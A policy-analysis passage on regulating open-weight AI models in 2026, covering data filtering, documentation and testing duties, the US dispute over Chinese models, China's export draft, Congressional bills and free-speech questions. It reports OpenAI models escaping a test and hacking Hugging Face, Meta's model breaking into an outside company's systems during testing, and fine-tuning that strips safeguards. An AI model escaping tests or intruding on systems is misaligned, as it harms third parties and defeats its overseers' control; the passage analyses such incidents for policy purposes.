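Moonshot's filtering lowered its model's score by 9.5 points, from 90.5. OpenAI reduced several sets of biology data for gpt-oss by about half and also filtered out hazardous documents. To measure the effect of the reduction, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect. Halving the data on a subject is a weak form of filtering because a model can learn a fact from the copies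 that remain, so the result does not show that removing a subject thoroughly would fail.

Filtering probably works better against biological risks than against hacking. A developer can leave out documents about a particular pathogen, and the model would have trouble working out their contents from the rest of biology. Hacking ability is harder to filter out because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as writing and repairing programs. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was usually because of general weaknesses, such as giving up on a good approach too early or wasting time on slow commands. Any training that corrects those habits for ordinary programming will also make the model better at hacking. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, which may explain much of the 81%.

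With modular training, a developer would train certain parts of the model to hold the hazardous knowledge, then delete those parts before publishing the weights. Vetted defenders could still use the complete version, which could save the cost of training two models. But modular training has the same limitation as filtering, because general skills are hard to isolate. It may be good enough for biology, but for hacking, neither method can replace testing what the finished model can do.

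### What a documentation duty would add

A general duty to document would improve on current practice if it specified what the document must contain. According to the Hugging Face statistics, nearly all popular models would already satisfy a rule that required only a model card. A useful rule would require each developer to list the main sources of training data, the models whose output it used, the training compute, and the safety tests it ran with their results, and to write "not tested" where that is true. Small groups could comply easily, and buyers could compare models line by line. The EU asks for much of this but exempts qualifying open-source models from most of it.

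Outsiders cannot tell whether a model like K3 crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP unless the developer discloses the number of training tokens. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, and a model that does so crosses the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, which is close to what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

Tests showed that the modified gpt-oss could beat experts on questions the released version refused to answer, and that K3.1 Pro could exploit four out of five recent flaws. Even a complete description of data and compute would not have revealed either fact. A documentation duty can require a developer to publish the tests it has run, but a developer that would rather not know the results can comply by running none.

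Capability tests cannot cover every model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that tests on modified models are especially hard to run at scale because of the computing they need. Even a good test depends on assumptions about the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that developers state the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. OpenAI stated some of these, but METR points out that OpenAI's study did not cover a case in which a biology company extensively retrains the model for legitimate reasons and publishes the result, which someone else could then misuse. Tests also go out of date, because people who download gpt-oss now can use better tools than the fairly simple ones OpenAI gave it in 2025.

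A rule that requires testing for only some models therefore needs a better way to choose them than training compute, which would have missed gpt-oss. The scores in developers' own announcements would be a reasonable start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on a public test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. A regulator could require a hacking test for any model that scores this close to the best closed models in coding. Developers might respond by publishing fewer scores, but that would make it harder to persuade customers that their models are good.

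## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

Moonshot chose its own tests for Kimi K3, and no American official could have stopped it from publishing the weights. K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price, and any American company could download it. Within two weeks of K3's announcement in July 2026, US officials had threatened sanctions, more than a hundred companies had signed a letter against restrictions, and Anthropic had published its objections to the letter.

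### What officials were considering

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that officials had looked at several measures the year before. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The White House considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Other officials worked on supply-chain rules and a public security warning. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those colleagues had left by the time K3 appeared. Just Security also lists proposals to use emergency economic powers and to ban Chinese models in government systems.

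People often called all of this a "ban", although the measures would bind different people and miss different risks:

| Option | Who would have to comply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by country of origin | American hosts and users of Chinese models, however harmless | Dangerous models from other countries, and copies abroad |
| Ban on business use, or liability for it | American companies that host or use the models | Attackers, who can download the weights themselves |
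| Tests for capable models of any origin | Developers near the frontier, open or closed | Foreign developers who refuse the tests |

The Entity List is the best-known tool for a ban by origin. In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a laboratory's models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, disagrees because a listing restricts what Americans may supply to the company and does not stop them from downloading a public file. Listing Moonshot might make it harder for the company to get American chips for its next model, but Americans could still download K3. An attempt to ban the file itself under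 emergency powers would run into a legal exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. Stout therefore expects rules on services and transactions to hold up best in court.

In October, the US government went ahead with one restriction based on origin, ordering its civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, according to a protest by China's commerce ministry in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A government can reasonably be cautious about its own suppliers, but nationality is a very poor guide to what a model can do. A rule based on it would cover a small Chinese translation model but not an American model that hacks as well as K3.

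Officials gave a different reason for the sanctions they threatened in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that they accused Moonshot of building K3 through large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable model, while they defended open weights in general. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the accusation because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account. Stout argues that the company selling access is best placed to notice such activity. A penalty for theft requires proof of how a developer trained its model, but no judgement about whether the weights are dangerous, so it could not replace a release rule.

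### The letter of 24 July

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

The signatories first argue that open weights widen access, because a start-up, a university or a public body can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save expensive frontier models for the tasks that need them. They also argue that many companies can adapt and sell the same model, which creates competition in cloud services, chips and applications as well as among developers. Customers also gain control, they say, because they keep their own data and don't depend on a single provider. Anthropic's withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June is a good example of that dependence, though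 the letter doesn't mention it.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers will use. They say outsiders can examine open models and repair their faults, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure.

The letter's signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms", without explaining when a restriction would no longer be premature. This is the weakest part of the letter, because a restriction imposed only after a model has caused harm comes too late to control that model's weights.

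### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July. In it, Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He argues that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so rules on publishing weights would not help. He would instead keep advanced chips out of China and act against large-scale distillation.

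His second worry is misuse, including cyberattacks and biological attacks. He accepts that open weights may be riskier here, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would be pointless, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposes mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

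The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggested. Both oppose a ban and want targeted action against unlawful distillation. Amodei also accepts much of what the letter claims about access, competition and control. He rejects the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants to settle those questions by testing each model.

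A rule that treats open and closed models alike could still affect them very differently. The owner of a closed model can show that its filters and monitoring control a dangerous ability. The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that users will remove the safeguards, as OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. A closed model might therefore pass where an equally capable open one fails. That would be fair if the risks differ, but it could keep the most capable open models off the market. Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, which is an exaggeration for the many models below the threshold but has some merit for those above it.

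The proposal would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers, which Amodei partly admits when he writes that testing would have to be global. If Moonshot refused a test, the US government could punish it only by restricting American hosts and customers. Amodei had just dismissed such restrictions as useless against attackers, but they might still persuade a developer to take the test if it wants American customers.

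### Commercial interests and the charge of capture

Almost everyone in this dispute stood to gain or lose money. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. The August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* also lists several companies that host open models for a fee and many that build products on them. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Masnick credits Nvidia.

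Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open-weight one. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denies that this is his aim. Google and OpenAI also earn money from closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that they signed the letter only after people noticed their absence. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence of what legislation it would support.

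David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of regulatory capture, writing that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Outsiders can't check this claim, and Amodei's statement contradicts it in Anthropic's case.

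A rule can be good even if a company profits from it, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule would burden. A ban by origin would remove the closed laboratories' cheapest competitors without burdening those laboratories. Mandatory tests would apply to their own models too, including ones they were in a hurry to release. Regulatory capture would still be possible, for example if the threshold were low enough to reach small developers or the tests were too expensive for anyone to run on a free model. A government could reduce that danger by paying for the tests of free models.

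### How much open models are worth to their users

The letter gives no figures for any of the benefits it describes. Price is the easiest to measure. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about $46 per attempt instead of $85:

1 − 46/85 ≈ 0.46

A customer satisfied with a model from seven months earlier could thus save 46% on this kind of work, though the figure comes from a single type of task.

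It is harder to tell how much of the saving comes from openness. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) that any company with servers can offer the same open weights, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. But if US officials are right about distillation, some Chinese models are cheap partly because their developers copied expensive American work.

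Axios reports that American companies increasingly use Chinese open models, and Gupta and colleagues write that developers who want a downloadable model increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. This shows that the models are useful to those companies, but not how many new products they have made possible, since a company may have switched only to save money. The benefit to research is clearer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study them. OpenAI needed three Chinese models to estimate how much biological risk gpt-oss would add.

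Open weights might also slow innovation at the frontier. Stout quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who calls them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for a frontier model if it is worth the extra money. He adds that Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows and macOS and then became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a frontier developer has to pay for an enormous training run before it can sell anything. Neither argument includes an estimate of how much investment open weights have prevented or attracted.

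The evidence on the effects of export controls is better. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen of a 2007 American rule on exports to China. The controls reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but they also led the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents in the controlled technologies. This finding is most relevant to Amodei's proposal on chips, which may give the United States time while encouraging China to replace American suppliers.

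### An open-weight model in a real defence

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July was an unplanned test of the argument about defence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the intrusion after escaping from a test.

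The security team had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it first sent them to closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, through commercial interfaces. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and the logs contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. The stolen credentials and the attack data never left the company's systems.

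This is much stronger evidence than anything in the letter, because the attack was real and the closed models failed when the defenders needed them. A three-month wait before publication, one of the possible rules discussed in the previous section, would have kept GLM-5.2 from the team, since Z.AI had released it only in June. An older open model might have been good enough for reading logs, but the team would have had to find that out during the attack.

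This is a single incident, and Hugging Face had no closed model that would do the same work to compare with GLM-5.2. Developers of closed models could fix part of the problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions. That would not solve the privacy problem, and Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure. It also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Attackers can use GLM-5.2 just as freely, so the incident shows that open weights can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

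Amodei's main counterexample is biology. A security team can often repair a flaw quickly with help from the same kind of model that found it, but defence against a new virus requires clinical trials, factories and a way to reach millions of people. Amodei points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, and estimates that defence would take several years at best. A model might speed up vaccine design, but it can't do much to speed up trials, manufacturing or distribution.

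This part of his argument is convincing. He is less certain that a model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, and the evidence is still limited. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle the question even for mid-2025 models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but that does not show the instructions would have worked.

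A release rule could set a stricter limit for biology than for hacking. Developers would find a strict limit easier to meet in biology, because filtering the training data probably works better there.

### Proposals between a ban and no rule

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source software project Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that a government may sometimes have to block a release. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he would allow this only if there is clear evidence for a yes to both of these questions:

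1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of moving access to another country or channel?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud or abuse. He had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that an open-weight model had crossed this line, but he expected one to do so eventually. In all other cases, he would give each party duties that match what it controls. Developers would test models, repositories would check where files came from, and companies building products would limit what the models can do.

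Buytaert's test sets a limit that the letter lacks. Its second question is useful against symbolic bans, since blocking an American model achieves little if an equally capable Chinese one is already public. But both questions raise the problem of the rising baseline again, because the least careful developer in the world could weaken the case for blocking anyone else. A government also can't have clear evidence before publication unless somebody has tested the model, so applying Buytaert's standard depends on requiring models to be tested before release.

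MacCarthy would put that duty into the government's review of frontier models, which currently leaves out open-weight models. He opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from a check that closed models undergo. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Meta won't be able to withdraw those weights once they are published, so it would be strange to test version 1.2 less carefully than version 1.1.

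MacCarthy responds to the common objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That reply is weak, because the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer who does this. A better answer is to test the open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did.

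The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a model that fails. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and American law can reach both. His argument is strong for the largest models. At half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. A small criminal group would probably have to rent that hardware. But it could do so abroad, so MacCarthy also wants cooperation with China and would make safety compliance a condition of access to the American market. The present review can't provide that pressure. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the review depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill.

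The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes competing with Chinese models instead of restricting them. American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation without risking penalties for collusion. Gupta and colleagues would grant the safe harbour only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

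Unlike occasional releases such as gpt-oss, this would let developers plan ahead. But, as in the game by Qiu and colleagues, a laboratory would join only if the legal protection were worth more than the revenue it lost by opening its models. The evaluators would also face commercial pressure, because a failed test would delay a release the laboratory had promised.

### China's draft export controls

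Sacks had used K3 to argue against approval rules in the United States. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), his point was that Beijing would never accept such barriers. On 16 October, China's government proposed its own restrictions, on AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and was open for comment until 15 November, though exporters had to register certain transfers immediately.

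According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a report for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, the draft restricts a model's core technology if it meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The first figure is the same as California's threshold, but K3 would probably not reach it. With 104 billion parameters in use at a time, K3 would need about this many training tokens:

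10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴

That is 160 trillion, about ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. K3 easily meets the second condition because the draft counts all its parameters. A developer could avoid that condition by building a slightly smaller model, but the ranking would still cover that model if it were very capable. The ranking also adjusts as frontier models improve, without amendment, provided officials can agree on whose ranking to use.

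Technology already in the public domain through open-source releases is exempt, so the draft does not affect the published weights of K3. Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt. The commerce ministry promises simplified licensing for new open-source exports. Foreigners can keep using even restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because the controls apply to deploying or transferring the technology abroad.

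The ministry gives misuse, such as self-modifying malicious software, as one reason for the controls, but that aim alone would hardly explain an easier path for open-weight releases, which nobody can recall. China also gains from openness. The Jamestown Foundation explains that developers around the world improve the models Chinese companies release, which partly makes up for American limits on chips. The simplified path lets Beijing keep this advantage while examining a model before it leaves the country. The reported conditions don't include a safety test, so a licence would not assure foreign users that the model is safe.

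Observers disagree about how far Beijing will go. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the October draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) presents it as a warning that Beijing could stop open releases, not a decision to do so. An American company that builds on Qwen can keep the version it has downloaded but has no guarantee of getting the next one.

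The first results support the milder reading. On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, one of the year's most capable open releases, became available for download in November, so the draft did not prevent its release.

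## The bills before the US Congress: testing, licensing and liability for open weights

China's draft controls would let Beijing examine a capable open-weight model before it leaves the country. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had also proposed government powers over new models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

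None of the three bills is law. Maloy is the only Republican who formally supports any of them. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. All three would target models whose risk comes from what they can do rather than from the decisions they inform.

### Three degrees of control

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
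| Models covered | Frontier models, above 10²⁶ operations in the July version | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
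| Open weights | Publishing them counts as deployment in the July version | Covered if publishing weights counts as release | Covered if publishing weights counts as deployment |

Of the three bills, Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR as a full licensing regime, but they consider SAFE the strongest. That is reasonable, because a licence's strictness depends on the test a developer must pass to get it, and SAFE's evaluators would test a model both before the company's own staff could use it and before release. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

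FRONTIER grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to Policy Gradients, which supports the bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced FRONTIER in July with Trahan as a cosponsor. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not joined it. If California lowers its threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, as AB 1 proposes, an open-weight model could therefore be exempt from a federal law with a higher threshold but still be covered by California's.

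In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other safety and consumer groups had asked the Senate for more than FRONTIER offers. They called for safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE comes closest to these demands. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" and says it would include civil penalties and emergency powers.

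### How FRONTIER treats published weights

The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how a federal law could cover open weights without a separate rule for them. It sorts developers of frontier models by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each tier adds to the duties of the one above it in this table:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
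|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its risk management continuously |

The spending test is better than California's revenue threshold because a developer that gives its model away may spend billions on it and earn little.

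The bill's definition of "deploy", like SB 53's, includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a developer that publishes weights must publish a report by the same day. Releasing the weights of an existing model can also require a new risk assessment. This closes a gap, because if a company sells access to a closed model in January and publishes its weights in June, the January report may rely on filters and monitoring that the June release removes.

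The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is harder to defend. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it by regulation but not lower it. DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and probably Kimi K3 already fall below it. If more dangerous models do too, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

The bill handles the rising baseline better than most of the proposals in the previous sections. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is already available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's open model gives the same one. However, another part of the definition covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and doesn't rule out foundation models as the public source. A developer might argue that its rivals'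 open models have already made the help public. Congress could prevent this by adding the "other than a foundation model" qualification there too.

For very large developers, the assessor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is fairer to open weights than one based on risk alone, because the assessor also counts research and uses like Hugging Face's defence against its intruder. But it is very difficult to apply, because the assessor has to compare many small, likely benefits with a small chance of mass casualties.

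### Who would test, and what they stand to lose

In the July version, the Commerce Department would license assessors and could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. Assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

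These rules would probably make assessors cautious about open weights, because an assessor that approves a bad open release could lose its licence over a mistake the developer can't repair. When the developer chooses and pays its assessor, the assessor is also under pressure to approve the release, so the bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would have removed most of this control. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and the government could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This objection is convincing, especially for open weights, because a thorough test includes expensive fine-tuning of the model to cause harm. Hashim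 still thought the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and automated AI research, and Anthropic later suggested that it would address some of the criticism in future proposals.

SAFE would not let developers choose their own assessors, but the government would need enough skilled staff to test every covered model promptly. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect. If the US government has too few evaluators, an open-weight developer could wait months for a test while closed competitors with larger legal departments get theirs first.

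### One release under each bill

Suppose an American company trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The company is "very large" under FRONTIER and publishes the weights on 1 March. On 10 March, a stranger spends $1,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards and posts the result. On 5 April, a criminal uses that version to build a tool that shuts down hospital computers and causes $1.2 billion in damage. In this example, the bill in question is fully in force.

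Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company must have a safety framework and an assessor before March. It must assess the model's risks under that framework and publish the results by 1 March. But the section on assessors doesn't require the company to wait for the assessor's approval before release, and a regular assessment report is due only every six months. An assessor that decides the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. That may be soon enough for a closed model, but open weights could be downloaded thousands of times in that period, unless the assessor sees the final model well before publication.

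The stranger probably has no duties under the bill, because FRONTIER defines a developer by the computing it used for training. The company's duties on 10 March are less clear. It must report any critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it happened. An open licence authorises modification, so the stranger's version normally wouldn't count. But if the licence forbids removing safeguards, a literal reading would make every such version reportable. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) mentions only unauthorised access to weights and exfiltration of them, which suggests the drafters were thinking of theft. Limiting the clause to nonpublic weights would solve this problem.

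The April attack passes the bill's $1 billion damage threshold, so the company should report it within 72 hours of learning that its model was probably involved. It could argue that a stranger's version is no longer its model, but reporting would be the safer choice. Each day past the deadline counts as a new violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so the company could owe up to $30 million if it reports 30 days late. If it did everything on time, it would owe no penalty under the bill's reporting and assessment sections for the attack itself. The hospitals would have to sue under ordinary law.

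Under MONITOR, the decisive step comes before 1 March, when an independent organisation evaluates the model and the company seeks approval. Officials would have to decide whether the model will be safe enough once people remove its safeguards. They would also need a rule for outsiders who modify the model. Requiring approval for every modified version would make ordinary fine-tuning impossible for small groups, but exempting them all would let a wealthy developer add dangerous abilities to someone else's model. The EU's approach, which measures the computing used for a modification, would separate most of these cases but miss the $1,000 removal of safeguards.

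SAFE would have government evaluators test the model before the company used or published it, and the Secretary could block the release. The company might also face a claim for damages after the attack. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". That wording clearly covers an agent that escapes a test and hacks another company. The hospital attack is a less clear case, because the criminal intended it and used a version of the model that a stranger had made. Whether the company would have to pay depends on whose intention matters and whether a modified copy is still the developer's model.

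### Would licensing and liability end open releases?

Open-weight developers have reason to fear licensing combined with liability. They would need an official's approval to publish a model's weights, and would then have to pay for harm that strangers did with copies the developers could no longer change.

A rough calculation shows how strongly liability could affect the decision to publish. Suppose a release is worth $20 million to its developer, with a one in 100 chance that a modified version causes $10 billion in damage. If the developer is liable for all of it, the expected cost is:

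0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

A company that could pay the whole amount would keep the model closed. But a company with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most $5 million and it would release the model. Strict liability could therefore stop releases by the richest developers, which can best afford careful testing, while having much less effect on smaller or foreign ones. Compulsory insurance would reduce the difference, but only if insurers were willing to cover a model that can't be recalled.

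The bills justify only part of the fear. The July version of FRONTIER requires large developers to register each year and pay a fee, but it requires neither a licence for each release nor payment for harm caused by modified copies. Hashim and colleagues describe the licence as part of MONITOR and the liability regime as part of SAFE. SAFE comes closest to combining the two, because it also requires a model to meet federal standards before release. It would seriously threaten open releases if courts held the original developer responsible for every modified copy.

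Sponsors mainly answer that the rules would bind few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the July bill, said that it would cover only "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He is right about open-weight models so far, since nearly all of them fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. His answer is less reassuring about the future, because open-weight developers will eventually train models above any fixed threshold.

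Maloy replies that companies building the most powerful systems should have to show they've "done their homework" before those systems go into wide use. This is a good argument for testing an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, but it doesn't justify making the developer pay for every later misuse even if the developer tested the model carefully.

Congress could keep developers' incentive to test without making publication uninsurable. A developer could be liable for harm from modified versions if it skipped the tests, hid a bad result or ignored a federal standard, but not if it followed the rules and a stranger later added an ability the model never had. This follows Dries Buytaert's principle of matching each party's duties to what it controls. The developer controls the training data, the tests and the decision to publish, while the stranger controls the modification. The hospital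 case would then depend on whether the company had tested what its model could do after $1,000 of fine-tuning.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a more direct threat to open weights. Congressman Ted Lieu introduced it in July with Republican Nathaniel Moran, and it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If this duty covers downloaded copies, it would prohibit open release of those systems, as the original shutdown duty in SB 1047 could have done. The sponsors should say whether they want that result.

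### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment may prevent some of these rules from taking effect. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing before a court has found that they did anything unlawful. A speaker who faces a fine can still publish and argue in court afterwards, but under a licensing system an official can suppress speech merely by not answering an application.

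The closest precedent comes from the 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption software as subject to export controls and told him he needed a licence, even to post the code online. In Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that the code was speech, because cryptographers use source code to express and exchange scientific ideas. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for some applications, and did not let courts properly review a refusal.

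Bernstein is a weaker precedent than people often suggest. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before any new ruling. The original panel had also stressed that it was not saying all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people generally can't read.

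Like object code, weights aren't written by hand, and nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. The government can also argue that a release rule regulates what the weights do, such as finding software flaws, and not any message. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). It treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's function.

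The other side also has a good case. Researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study how a model works, reproduce its results and build on it. They examine weights with tools, much as scientists use instruments to examine other data that nobody can read directly. A model also produces words, so a rule that blocks it because of what it might write looks more like a content restriction than a rule about a DVD program does.

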